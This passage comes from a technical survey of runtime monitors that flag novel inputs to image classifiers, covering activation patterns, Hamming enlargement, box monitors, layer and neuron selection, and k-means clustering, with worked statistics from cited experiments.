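As with the volume of a box, the share of patterns covered does not limit the miss rate, because novel inputs, like ordinary ones, are not spread evenly over all patterns. If novel inputs were spread evenly, the digit monitor at distance 2 would miss fewer than one in 200,000 of them.

In the independent model with 40 neurons and 6,000 recorded inputs, enlarging the set to distance 2 raises the share of ordinary inputs that the monitor accepts from about 20% to 78%, yet the enlarged set still contains under 0.001% of all patterns. Such a small set can accept most inputs if it contains the patterns they usually produce. Novel inputs that tend to produce the same patterns would be accepted just as often.

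This can happen even when novel inputs share only the number of active neurons with ordinary ones. In *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, Ahmad and Hawkins (2016) model pattern recognition by brain cells mathematically and count matches between patterns with a fixed number of active cells. The same counting works for inactive neurons. With 40 neurons, 91,390 patterns have exactly four neurons off. Of these, 145, or 0.16%, lie within distance 2 of any given one. That is about two million times the share for all patterns, and 6,000 well-spread recorded patterns could cover the whole group.

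Ahmad and Hawkins obtain extremely low false-match rates for layers with thousands of cells, but they assume random patterns. Trained networks can map very different inputs to the same patterns. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe this as folding, where inputs that are far apart end up with similar patterns. The Hamming distance between the patterns can even fall while the distance between the inputs grows.

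He et al. observed strong crowding when they fed random inputs to digit networks with 40, 50 or 60 hidden neurons. The redundancy ratio exceeded 0.8, so there were fewer than one-fifth as many patterns as inputs. The monitor's miss rate on such inputs depends mainly on whether its record includes a few common patterns. If it has recorded those patterns, it misses large numbers of inputs, even if it covers almost none of the possible patterns. Otherwise, it can detect nearly all of these inputs despite covering many other patterns.

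An on-off pattern also discards the strength of the activations. Multiplying a feature vector by any positive number leaves its pattern unchanged, so the monitor cannot detect novel inputs that only scale the whole layer's activations up or down. Sateesan and Dushku's first design had a related problem. It reduced measurements to bits that preserved a vector's direction but not its length. It flagged 0.27% of house-number images given to a CIFAR-10 network and 0.71% of ordinary images, so it was slightly more likely to accept a novel image than an ordinary one.

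### The 2018 experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested Hamming enlargement on two image classifiers. One, a digit classifier, had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, followed by fully connected layers of 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons and an output layer. The monitor covered all 40 neurons of the last hidden layer and all ten classes. The network classified 99.34% of training images and 98.81% of validation images correctly.

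The traffic-sign network also had two convolutional layers, followed by layers of 240 and 84 neurons and an output for 43 classes. Its accuracy was 99.98% in training and 96.73% in validation. The monitor covered only the stop sign class. It tracked 21 of the 84 neurons, chosen for their influence on the output, so there were fewer possible patterns than with all 84.

The first two columns of results below come from the paper. The last two follow from them and the digit network's error rate of 1.19%.

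| Monitor | Distance | Images flagged | Flagged images that are errors | Share of all errors flagged | Share of correct images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | unknown | unknown |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | unknown | unknown |
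| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | unknown | unknown |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | unknown | unknown |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that warnings become rarer and more often correct as the distance grows. Those figures do not measure missed errors. The digit monitor misses 31% of the network's errors without enlargement and 84% at distance 2.

The digit percentages fit a validation set of 10,000 images with 119 errors. Subtracting each row from the one before gives the error rate at each distance from the record:

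| Distance to the nearest recorded pattern of the predicted class | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,234 | 37 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 565 | 38 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 141 | 25 | 18% |
| 3 or more | 60 | 19 | 32% |

The error rate rises with each step in Hamming distance, so the distance helps show how far to trust this network. A single cut-off discards some of that information. The network is about 17 times as likely to be wrong about an image at distance 1 as about one with a recorded pattern, but the monitor with a cut-off of 2 accepts both.

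The stop-sign results come from far fewer images. The smallest counts that fit the percentages are 79, 36, 17 and 11 warnings among 240 images at distances 0 to 3, of which 8, 7, 7 and 6 correctly flagged errors. By these counts, enlarging the set to distance 3 cut false alarms from 71 to 5 and missed two of the eight errors detected at distance 0. This looks much better than the digit result, but one or two images could change it. If six of 11 warnings are correct, the true share of correct warnings could plausibly be from 23% to 83%.

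The share of stop-sign errors that the monitor caught is unknown because the paper gives the network's error rate only for all 43 classes together. That rate, 3.27%, does not correspond to a whole number of errors among 240 images.

All the errors in this experiment are misclassified images of known digits and signs, so the results do not include a miss rate for novel inputs, which can behave differently. When the network mistakes a 4 for a 9, the monitor compares the image's pattern with the record for 9, which may well lack a pattern partly typical of a 4. For an image of an unknown object, there is no similar reason to expect a rare pattern. The image might still produce one, or it might produce one of the common patterns that many random inputs share.

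Cheng and colleagues also note that the share of correct warnings stays the same in operation only if the data do not shift. They tested the monitor on a system that identifies the car ahead on a motorway, where such shifts are a practical concern, but published no error rates for that test.

### Several bits per neuron

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* also proposes using two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals an activation falls in. The engineer sets the three thresholds that separate the intervals for each neuron. If one threshold is zero, the two-bit record is at least as fine as the on-off record. So if neither set of patterns is enlarged, the two-bit record raises at least as many false alarms and misses no more novel inputs.

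The number of possible patterns grows from 2^d to 4^d, and exact repeats become much rarer. If each neuron is off for 10% of inputs, as in the earlier model, and its positive activations are divided into three equally likely intervals, two inputs agree on a neuron with probability 0.1² + 3 × 0.3² = 0.28. With 21 neurons, the chance that they share a whole pattern falls from 1.5% to about 2 in a trillion. Unless the real neurons are strongly correlated, such a monitor would need a great deal of enlargement.

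But Hamming distance is a poor basis for enlarging these patterns. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues point out that the distance no longer has a physical interpretation when a neuron has several bits. The middle column shows the two-bit code, and the last column an alternative called a thermometer code.

| Interval | Two-bit code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|
| lowest | 00 | 000 |
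| second | 01 | 001 |
| third | 10 | 011 |
| highest | 11 | 111 |

In the two-bit code, moving from the second interval to the third changes both bits, while moving from the second to the highest changes only one. If the record contains 01, the second interval, enlarging the record by one step adds the lowest and highest intervals but not the third, which is next to the second. A monitor could then accept a large change in activation and flag a small one.

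The thermometer code has one bit per threshold, so the distance between two codes is the number of thresholds that lie between the activations. The three-bit strings used in the search for empty corners of a box work this way. The code repairs the ordering, but a distance of one can still mean a tiny change in one neuron's activation and a huge change in another's, depending on where the thresholds are. A threshold above zero also doesn't mark a point where the network switches to a different linear function. With about 200 variables in a decision diagram, a monitor can cover 200 neurons at one bit each, but only 100 at two bits and 66 at three.

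The placement of the thresholds matters more than their number. If two thresholds sit just outside a neuron's smallest and largest recorded activations, its activation for every training input falls between them. When this is true for all neurons, the monitor records only one pattern and is a box.

Sateesan and Dushku use this equivalence in their final design, which monitors eight measurements, such as a layer's average activation, with a range for each class. A thermometer code with thresholds exactly at the limits of these ranges gave the same decisions as checking the ranges directly. An earlier version had 15 thresholds per measurement, spaced so that equal numbers of ordinary inputs fell between them. The outermost thresholds were at the 6.25th and 93.75th percentiles, but the accepted range ran from the 0.0625th to the 99.9375th. Because no threshold was near either limit, the monitor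 could not detect when a value had left the range and accepted everything.

Equally spaced thresholds did little better. When the researchers corrupted a network's stored weights so that its accuracy fell by 49.6 percentage points, the monitor flagged 2.0% of inputs with these thresholds and 66.6% with thresholds at the range limits. The test used network faults rather than novel inputs, but rounding a range outwards to the nearest threshold has the same effect in both cases.

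## Which layer and which neurons to monitor

Whatever abstraction it uses, a monitor can detect a novel input only through the neurons it observes. Each added neuron is also another way for an ordinary input to fall outside what the monitor has recorded.

### Do late layers separate novel inputs?

For known classes, good evidence supports Henzinger and colleagues' assumption that late layers produce similar values within a class and different values between classes. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) explain in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* that neural collapse contracts each class towards a single point and moves the class means as far apart as possible, and that it affects earlier layers to varying degrees. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse requires training well beyond the point where the network stops making errors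 on the training data, but the trend appears earlier.

Collapse should help a box monitor because it narrows the intervals without raising the expected false-alarm rate of a tight box. This holds only if new images collapse as much as the training images.

The assumption doesn't cover novel inputs, and researchers disagree about whether collapse makes them easier to detect. Harun and colleagues compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse detected novel inputs better, with a correlation of 0.77. They also trained new classifiers on each layer's features to recognise the novel classes, and the more collapsed layers did worse, with a correlation of −0.60. These layers had apparently lost information that distinguishes novel classes from one another, but detection only requires the novel vector to land away from the known classes.

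Much else changes with depth, so the correlations do not establish that collapse causes better detection. Harun and colleagues also trained networks with strong collapse near the output and little in the earlier layers, and report that these networks did well at both tasks.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that forcing collapse can make novel inputs harder to detect. Ray trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an extra penalty on the distance between each feature vector and the centre of its class. Accuracy rose, but the average AUROC for detecting novel inputs fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray's explanation is that overly tight clusters also shrink the gaps between classes. The result is weak evidence about a monitor built without novel data, because the difference is small and the detector's final stage was trained on 5,000 images of house numbers, one of the three kinds of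 novel input in the test.

Harun and colleagues cite a study by Haas and colleagues as evidence that collapse improves detection, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that collapse harms it.

There is a more specific reason to distrust late layers when all the training images are of one kind, such as X-rays. The features that make an image an X-ray do not help a network tell one disease from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that an ideal learner would discard them. Their learner minimises

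I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where x is the input, z the feature vector, y the class, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term penalises keeping information about the input, and the second rewards keeping information about the class. If the features that identify the kind of image are independent of those that identify the class, the best z contains no information about the former.

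Real networks compress their inputs less completely, so the measurements matter more than the theorem. For networks trained on medical images, Yang, Kar and colleagues report an FPR95 of 53% with handwritten digits as the novel inputs. Perfect separation would give 0% and chance 95%, so this is a poor result for images that no person would mistake for medical ones. But some of the information remained, since across the single-domain datasets one network's FPR95 was lower for images from other domains (38.9%) than for novel classes from its own domain (61.8%). CIFAR and ImageNet contain many kinds of image, which may be why this problem rarely shows up in benchmarks built on them.

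### Experiments that compare layers

Henzinger and colleagues tested all seven combinations of the last three hidden layers of their digit network. The monitor gave a warning if any monitored layer rejected the input. Monitoring more layers produced more warnings, and most of the additional ones were correct. The last hidden layer alone was precise enough when the network had been trained on many of the ten digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, the combination detected more than any single layer.

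A plausible explanation is that a network with few classes to separate needs less information about its input. In a fully collapsed layer, the means of C classes span only C − 1 dimensions. For a network trained on two digits, the two means lie on a single line, and many images of the other eight digits could land near one of them. Earlier layers may retain differences that the last layer has lost.

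Wu and colleagues compared the last four layers of a digit network, including the output layer. They built 480 monitors, one for each combination of the four layers, ten classes and 12 clustering settings. On digits, with clothing as the novel inputs, the output layer gave the best combination of precision (the share of warnings that are correct) and recall (the share of novel inputs detected). On Fashion-MNIST, the fourth layer from the end was better in most cases than the three after it. They conclude that no general law yet predicts the best layer.

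The Fashion-MNIST result is notable because earlier layers are usually wider, and a wider layer has a higher upper limit on its false-alarm rate. In this digit network, the fourth layer from the end has 160 neurons and the output layer has 10. With 6,000 recorded vectors and one tight box per class, the limit is 5.3% for the wider layer and 0.3% for the output layer. If the clothing network had the same layer sizes, its wider layer must have detected enough additional novel inputs to outweigh the higher limit on false alarms.

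Yahiaoui and colleagues distinguished near from far novel inputs, which helps explain why no single layer is always best. They started with the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 and added up to four convolutional layers. The table gives the AUROC.

| Monitored layers | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
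| With 1 convolutional layer | 92.9% | 90.3% | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| With 2 | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| With 3 | 95.2% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| With 4 | 95.5% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 76.2% |

On CIFAR-100, adding four layers improved far detection by 6.4 points and worsened near detection by 3.4. Both changes were well above the variation between runs, which was less than one point. On CIFAR-10, far detection improved by 2.9 points, and near detection hardly changed.

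Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to the features each layer responds to. A neuron in an early convolutional layer depends on a small patch of the image, so it reacts to edges, colours and fine texture. Images of house numbers or surface textures differ from CIFAR photographs in these features, but photographs of unfamiliar animals do not. For those photographs, monitoring the early layers adds little useful information and more intervals that ordinary inputs can violate.

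The way the monitor combines the layers may also contribute. Its exceedance count gives every value equal weight, but a convolutional layer with 512 channels supplies 1,536 values, compared with 512 from the penultimate layer. Adding one such layer to the penultimate layer therefore makes it the source of three quarters of the possible exceedances. A weighted count might preserve more of the near detection, and Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest weighting as future work.

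Adding a layer can make a monitor worse even when the monitor learns its own weights. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a small network to predict when a laser-based object detector for vehicles misses an object. They tested all seven combinations of three monitored layers. The best pair, an early and a middle layer, reached an AUROC of 70.4%, compared with 69.4% for the middle layer alone and 63.7% for the latest layer alone. Adding the latest layer to that pair lowered the AUROC to 69.2%. The differences are small, and the task is to detect missed objects rather than novel inputs, but the result is another exception to the preference for late layers. Earlier work on these detectors attributes the advantage of early layers to their higher spatial resolution, which suits sparse laser measurements.

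### Separate monitors or one joined vector

An engineer who monitors several layers can build an abstraction for each layer and accept an input only if all of them accept it. The engineer can instead concatenate the layers' feature vectors and build one abstraction in the larger space. With one tight box per class, both monitors give the same warnings, because a box checks each neuron separately.

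Separate monitors for each layer and a joined monitor across layers differ when a class has several boxes. Suppose two layers have one neuron each, and the training inputs of a class form two groups. In one group, both activations lie between 0 and 1, and in the other, both lie between 5 and 6. Separate monitors accept the vector (0.5, 5.5) because each value lies in a range seen at its own layer during training. A joined monitor with one box per group rejects it because no training input combined a low value at one layer with a high value at the other.

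With ten clusters per class at each of four layers, separate monitors accept up to 10,000 combinations of boxes, while a joined monitor with ten clusters accepts ten. If both use the same grouping of the training inputs, the joined monitor is at least as fine, so it misses no more novel inputs but raises at least as many false alarms. If each layer has its own clustering, the joined monitor may accept some inputs that the separate monitors reject, and vice versa.

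Henzinger and colleagues use separate monitors for different layers. A joined vector would retain the dependencies between layers, but they consider these less important because each layer already builds on the one before. They also point out that joining layers increases the dimension, which is a particular problem for clustering. Yahiaoui and colleagues avoid much of this problem by clustering the training images on one set of features and then building the boxes on a larger joined vector.

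False alarms can accumulate when an input must pass every layer's monitor. The combined false-alarm rate is at least the highest single-layer rate and at most the sum of all the layers' rates. The upper bound holds however the layers' false alarms overlap, so an engineer can guarantee a combined rate of at most 5% over four layers by limiting each layer to 1.25%.

With one tight box per class, monitoring the last three hidden layers of the digit network (280 neurons in total) instead of only the last one raises the upper limit on the false-alarm rate from 1.3% to 9.3%. The actual increase was presumably much smaller, because most of the extra warnings in Henzinger and colleagues' experiment were correct. A smaller increase would occur if the same unusual digits tended to produce extreme values at all three layers.

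Scale also matters if the monitor adds up how far the values lie outside their intervals, because a layer with large activations would dominate the sum. Yahiaoui and colleagues divide most groups of values by the group's norm, separately for each input. This again makes the monitor less sensitive to the overall strength of the activations.

### Effective dimension

The number of neurons is a poor guide to how strict a monitor is, because some neurons duplicate information from others. For example, suppose we start with a single neuron whose tight interval comes from 1,000 recorded vectors, and 30% of novel inputs fall outside that interval.

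| Monitored neurons | False alarms | Novel inputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| The original neuron | 0.2% | 30% |
| The original and 100 exact copies | 0.2% | 30% |
| The original and 100 independent neurons that respond to novel inputs as to ordinary ones | 18% | 43% |
| The original and 9 independent neurons that are equally informative | 2% | 97% |

Copies of the original neuron don't change the monitor's warnings, because an input outside one interval is outside all of them. The 100 uninformative neurons flag the same share of ordinary inputs as of the novel inputs that the original neuron missed, so their additional warnings are no better than random ones. The nine informative neurons detect many more novel inputs while adding few false alarms. An additional neuron is therefore worth monitoring if it flags a larger share of the novel inputs that the others miss than of ordinary inputs.

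Copies do matter for a monitor that counts how many neurons leave their intervals. A neuron with 100 copies adds 101 to the count whenever it leaves its interval, which can outweigh many independent signals.

One way to define the effective dimension of a box is the number of independent neurons that would give the same false-alarm rate. For a tight box around n recorded vectors it is approximately

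−(n/2) · ln(1 − false-alarm rate).

If a monitor on 512 neurons with 1,000 recorded vectors flags 12% of ordinary held-out images, its effective dimension is about 64. Repeating the measurement after adding a layer shows how many independent neurons that layer is equivalent to. The estimate is meaningful only if the recorded and held-out vectors are exchangeable, since overfitting also raises the false-alarm rate.

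Another common measure is effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the feature vectors vary substantially. *Beyond the Class Subspace* calls a fall in this rank dimensional collapse, and finds a particularly severe form in networks trained on a single kind of image. A low rank does not guarantee few false alarms. In the earlier example of 40 neurons that respond to different angles of a line, one number determines every activation, but each neuron reaches its maximum on a different image.

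The effective dimension of a box for one class depends only on variation within that class, not on the C − 1 dimensional arrangement of the class means, which describes differences between classes. For example, the means of ten classes may span nine dimensions while activations within each class vary in hundreds of directions.

### Choosing individual neurons

Since dropping a neuron can only reduce false alarms and increase misses, the aim is to drop neurons that cause many false alarms and reveal few novel inputs.

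Cheng and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, choose neurons by their influence on the predicted class. For each neuron i in the monitored layer, they compute

|∂n_c / ∂n_i|,

the size of the change in the output for class c when the neuron's activation changes slightly. They keep the neurons with the largest values. In the last hidden layer, if the output layer applies no further function, this derivative is simply the weight that connects the neuron to the class output. Because the method uses the absolute value, it also keeps neurons that count strongly against the class. Such a neuron is likely to be off for most stop signs, so it would be suspicious if it were on.

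The stop sign monitor covers 21 of the layer's 84 neurons, so each pattern it accepts matches 2⁶³ patterns of the full layer. Cheng and colleagues did not report results for all 84 neurons. Henzinger and colleagues tried to build a pattern monitor on a layer of this size and ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes.

Ranking neurons by output weight is flawed because it depends on how each neuron is scaled. Rescaling a ReLU neuron, as in the earlier example about volume, can make its output weight ten times smaller without changing the predictions or the on-off patterns, so the neuron may drop out of the selection. Multiplying each output weight by the standard deviation of the neuron's activation would remove this dependence. It would also favour neurons that vary over those that have a large weight but hardly change.

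Henzinger and colleagues say that only some neurons are usually relevant to a class and that principal component analysis can identify them, but they leave this to future work. Principal component analysis replaces the neurons' axes with new ones, called principal components. The first points in the direction in which the recorded vectors vary most, and each later one points in the direction of greatest remaining variation. An engineer can then build a box on these components instead of on the neurons.

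In the earlier example of two neurons whose activations never differ by more than 0.1, the two components are essentially the neurons' sum and difference. A box on both components rejects the novel vector (0.9, 0.1), because the difference of 0.8 is far outside the recorded range. But the difference varies little in training, so someone reducing the dimension would probably discard it. The monitor would then accept the vector, because its sum of 1.0 is in the middle of the recorded range.

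Keeping all the components also causes problems when data are scarce. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the feature vectors for a class can vary in at most 499 directions. With 512 features, at least 13 components have no recorded variation. The box has zero width along them, so almost any new image would trigger a warning. With slightly more data, the box would have some width along every component but would still fit the recorded vectors too closely along the narrowest ones.

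### Summaries of convolutional channels

A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at many positions in the image. The results for one filter form a channel, a grid with one value per position. In a ResNet-18 adapted to CIFAR images, the last convolutional layers each have 512 channels with 16 positions per channel, or 8,192 values. Layers in an earlier group each have 128 channels with 256 positions per channel, or 32,768 values. Monitoring every value would add many intervals. It would also make the monitor sensitive to the object's position, since moving a cat a few pixels changes which grid positions have high values.

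Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore reduce each channel to three numbers, computed from the values before ReLU:

- the activation fraction, which is the share of positions with a positive value
- the minimum over all positions
- the maximum over all positions

A channel with the values −3, −1, 0.5 and 2 has an activation fraction of 0.5, a minimum of −3 and a maximum of 2. Rearranging the values changes none of these three summaries. For 512 channels with 16 values each, the summaries reduce 8,192 values to 1,536.

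The researchers compared boxes built on each summary with boxes built on the penultimate layer and on everything combined. The combined version uses two convolutional layers. The figures are again AUROC values.

| Features in the box | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| Minimum | 94.3% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 77.9% |
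| Maximum | 93.3% | 89.7% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Activation fraction | 95.8% | 90.2% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| Combined | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The activation fraction was best for far inputs on CIFAR-10 but worst by a wide margin for near inputs on CIFAR-100, where it trailed the penultimate layer by 7.6 points. How often a filter responds across an image apparently reflects the image's general texture but not which of many similar objects it contains. The combination has the highest average over the four columns, 87.7%, but the minimum alone averages 87.3% and uses far fewer values. The three summaries therefore seem to measure much of the same information.

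Yatbaz and colleagues instead use the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles as summaries. A percentile depends less on a single position than a minimum or maximum does, so it should be more stable on ordinary inputs. But it could also hide a novel object that fills only a small part of the image.

### Neurons that suffice to certify a class

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) use mathematical proof to select neurons. They describe each class by a single pattern in which every neuron is on, off or free to be either. They begin by fixing each neuron whose state is the same for nearly all training inputs of the class. A verification program then tries to prove that the network assigns the class to every input with this pattern, or at least to every such input near a reference example. If the proof succeeds, the algorithm tries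 freeing the fixed neurons one at a time, and keeps each one free only if the proof still succeeds. At the end, freeing any neuron that is still fixed would make the proof fail.

For a digit-recognition network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the initial pattern for the digit 0 fixed 751 neurons and matched 71.5% of the test images of that digit. The final pattern fixed 480 neurons and matched 98.8%. In a smaller network for diagnosing breast cancer, the number of fixed neurons for one of the two classes fell from 102 to 31, and the share of matching test cases rose from 81.4% to 95.4%.

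If these patterns served as monitors, warnings on test images of 0 would fall from 28.5% to 1.2%. The 271 freed neurons alone caused nearly all of the original warnings. Each initially fixed neuron was in its usual state for at least 99% of the training images, but with 751 neurons even rare deviations affect many images. These deviations evidently often occur on the same images, since if 751 independent neurons each deviated on 1% of images, the pattern would reject 99.9% of them.

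The procedure is slow, since it needed 751 attempted proofs for the digit 0. A faster version, which frees random groups of neurons, needed 33 and ended with 532 fixed neurons and a match rate of 93.0%.

The proof guarantees that the network gives the same label to every input in the certified region, but it does not show that the remaining neurons can detect novelty. If the region contains a picture of a shirt, the network gives it that label too, which is the kind of error a novelty monitor should catch. Geng and colleagues tested known classes and adversarial images, not novel classes. In a large ImageNet network, for which proofs are not yet practical, their estimated patterns rejected every adversarial image. But these patterns matched only about 40% of the training images of their own class, so a monitor that used them would also warn about most ordinary inputs.

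### Can neurons chosen for known classes miss novel inputs?

A neuron that hardly affects the known classes may still respond strongly to a novel input. Suppose a neuron in a traffic-sign network helps to distinguish triangular signs but has almost no weight for the stop sign. If the network mistakes an unfamiliar triangular object for a stop sign, this neuron could reveal the error, but selecting neurons by output weight would have excluded it. Cheng and colleagues' stop-sign experiment included no novel inputs, so it does not show how serious this problem is.

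Detectors that use the discarded directions provide indirect evidence. One of them, ViM, combines the network's outputs with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. Yahiaoui and colleagues' comparison includes ViM and a detector that uses only the highest output probability. The table gives ViM's AUROC minus the simpler detector's, in percentage points.

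| Training data | Far inputs | Near inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +2.8 | +0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | +3.9 | −5.3 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | +1.1 | −4.7 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | +7.5 | −3.9 |

ViM was better for far inputs on all four datasets and worse for near inputs on three. It also uses the outputs differently, so the discarded directions may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern resembles the effect of adding early layers and suggests that the objection applies mainly to far inputs. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* likewise proposes treating the main and the remaining directions separately, so that the large variation between classes does not hide the rest.

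Yang, Kar and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they used features from a network pretrained on varied images, without fine-tuning it on the narrow dataset. These features were much better than the fine-tuned network's at detecting images from other domains, with an FPR95 of 0.9% compared with 38.9%. They were worse at detecting novel classes from the same domain, with an FPR95 of 79.7% compared with 61.8%.

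To fix this, they use both networks. A filter first measures the distance from the input's pretrained features to their 50th-nearest neighbour in the training data, and rejects the input if the distance is too large. Inputs that pass go to a second detector, which uses the features of the network trained on the known classes. The filter's threshold accepts 99% of the training images, so it should add about one false alarm per 100 ordinary inputs if new images lie as close to the training data as the training images do to one another.

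## How finely to divide the training data and how far to enlarge

After choosing which neurons to monitor, an engineer can still adjust how much a box monitor accepts by splitting each class into clusters with a box for each, widening the boxes, or allowing an input to fall outside some intervals without triggering a warning. Splitting tends to detect more novel inputs but also to raise more false alarms. Widening the boxes or allowing inputs outside some intervals reduces false alarms but causes the monitor to miss some novel inputs.

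### How k-means chooses the clusters

k-means divides vectors into k groups around k centres. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts from provisional centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats both steps until no vector changes group. The aim is a low inertia, which is the sum of the squared distances from the vectors to their cluster means.

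The algorithm needs k in advance. Henzinger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues start with one cluster and add more until an extra cluster reduces the inertia by less than a chosen fraction τ (tau):

1 − inertia(k + 1) / inertia(k) < τ.

With τ = 1, each class keeps a single box. As τ approaches 0, the rule moves towards a separate box for every vector. The earlier example of a neuron with the activations 0, 4, 6 and 10 shows the steps:

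| Clusters | Inertia | Reduction from the row above | Total length of the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 69% | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

At τ = 0.7 the rule keeps one cluster, because it stops before the first split and never reaches the larger reduction after it. At τ = 0.65 it produces four. With thousands of vectors the curve is smoother, but the rule can still stop just before a useful split.

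Splitting the training data helps because the smaller boxes enclose less empty space. In the earlier example, the two neurons never differ by more than 0.1, and their vectors fill 19% of the square box around them. Cutting the data where the first neuron equals 0.5 gives two boxes that cover 60% of the square, and cutting it into five equal slices gives boxes that cover 36%. Two boxes are enough to reject the novel vector (0.9, 0.1).

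With many neurons, the data would have to be divided into too many clusters. If a layer consists of 20 independent pairs like this one, halving the data along one pair leaves it undivided along the other 19. Halving it along all 20 takes 2²⁰ clusters, or about a million, but a class of digits has only 6,000 vectors.

Dimension also affects the stopping rule. If the activations of d neurons are independent and evenly spread over equal ranges, the best first split lowers the inertia by a fraction of 0.75/d. For 40 neurons this is 1.9%, so the rule would never split such a class at τ = 0.07, the value Henzinger and colleagues used for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. A class that splits at this setting therefore has some structure, such as separate groups or strong correlations.

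### What small clusters cost

Each box is now built from fewer vectors. The rank argument applies to a cluster as it does to a class, so a new member of a cluster with m recorded vectors falls outside a given neuron's interval with probability 2/(m + 1). The table uses this probability to estimate the share of ordinary inputs that fall outside their own cluster's box, for a class with 5,000 training vectors, as in CIFAR-10, assuming clusters of equal size and independent neurons.

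| Clusters | Vectors per box | Outside, 40 neurons | Outside, 512 neurons | Average exceedances, 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1.6% | 18.5% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 7.7% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 500 | 15% | 87% | 2.0 |
| 70 | about 71 | 68% | over 99.9999% | 14 |

With 70 clusters and 512 neurons, about one ordinary input in two million fits its own cluster's box. Even if each of the other 69 boxes were as likely to contain the input, the monitor would accept fewer than one ordinary input in 25,000.

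This calculation is rough because the clustering depends on the recorded vectors, so a new vector is not fully exchangeable with them, and because real neurons are correlated. But the correlation would have to be extreme to make the monitor usable. If the 512 neurons behaved like 64 independent ones, 84% of ordinary inputs would still fall outside their own box.

### Distances in many dimensions

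k-means relies on some vectors being clearly closer to a centre than others, and this contrast fades as neurons are added. Suppose that each activation is independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The squared distance between two vectors is a sum of d terms with a mean of 1/6 each, so a typical distance is √(d/6). The sum grows in proportion to d, but its random variation grows only with √d. The standard deviation of the distance is therefore about 0.59/√d of its mean, or 9% for 40 neurons and 2.6% for 512.

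With 512 neurons and 5,000 recorded vectors, the nearest vector to a typical new one is about 8.4 away and the farthest about 10. In two dimensions, the farthest would typically be more than 100 times as far away as the nearest.

Real feature vectors are less extreme because the effect depends on how many independent directions they vary in. Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder could describe 128 activations with 8 numbers, and the same formula gives a variation of 21% for 8 independent numbers.

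Lloyd's algorithm has a further weakness in high dimensions, because each vector pulls the mean of its own cluster towards itself. Suppose two clusters of m vectors each have the same true centre, and each of the d neurons has variance σ². The expected squared distance from a vector to its own cluster's mean is dσ²(1 − 1/m), and to the other mean it is dσ²(1 + 1/m). The distance to its own cluster's mean is therefore smaller by 2dσ²/m, even though both clusters have the same true centre.

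If the true centres differ, a vector in the wrong cluster will on average move only if the squared distance between the centres exceeds roughly this amount. With 71 vectors per cluster, the centres have to be about 3.8σ apart for 512 neurons and about 1.1σ apart for 40.

*An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2025) proves that when this effect dominates, almost every division of the data is a fixed point, which the algorithm leaves unchanged. *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2026) extends the result to all approximately balanced divisions at once. The algorithm may leave one vector misplaced even when all the others are placed correctly. Starting from centres instead of a division does not help, since the first assignment produces a fixed point.

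These theorems apply only when the dimension is large compared with the number of vectors, so they do not cover 5,000 vectors with 512 features. CIFAR-100, with 500 images per class, comes closer to meeting this condition. The 2025 paper calls its bound conservative and leaves lower dimensions as an open question.

Hartigan's algorithm, a variant of k-means, avoids the problem by correcting for the vector's effect on the means. It multiplies the squared distance to the vector's own mean by m/(m − 1) and the squared distance to the other mean by m/(m + 1). In the example above, both products equal dσ², so the vector no longer appears closer to its own mean.

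Another remedy is to reduce the dimension before clustering. In a 2023 extension of their work, Lukina and colleagues did this by applying principal component analysis before k-means, which increased the share of warnings that were correct on handwritten digits.

### How sensitive is a monitor to τ?

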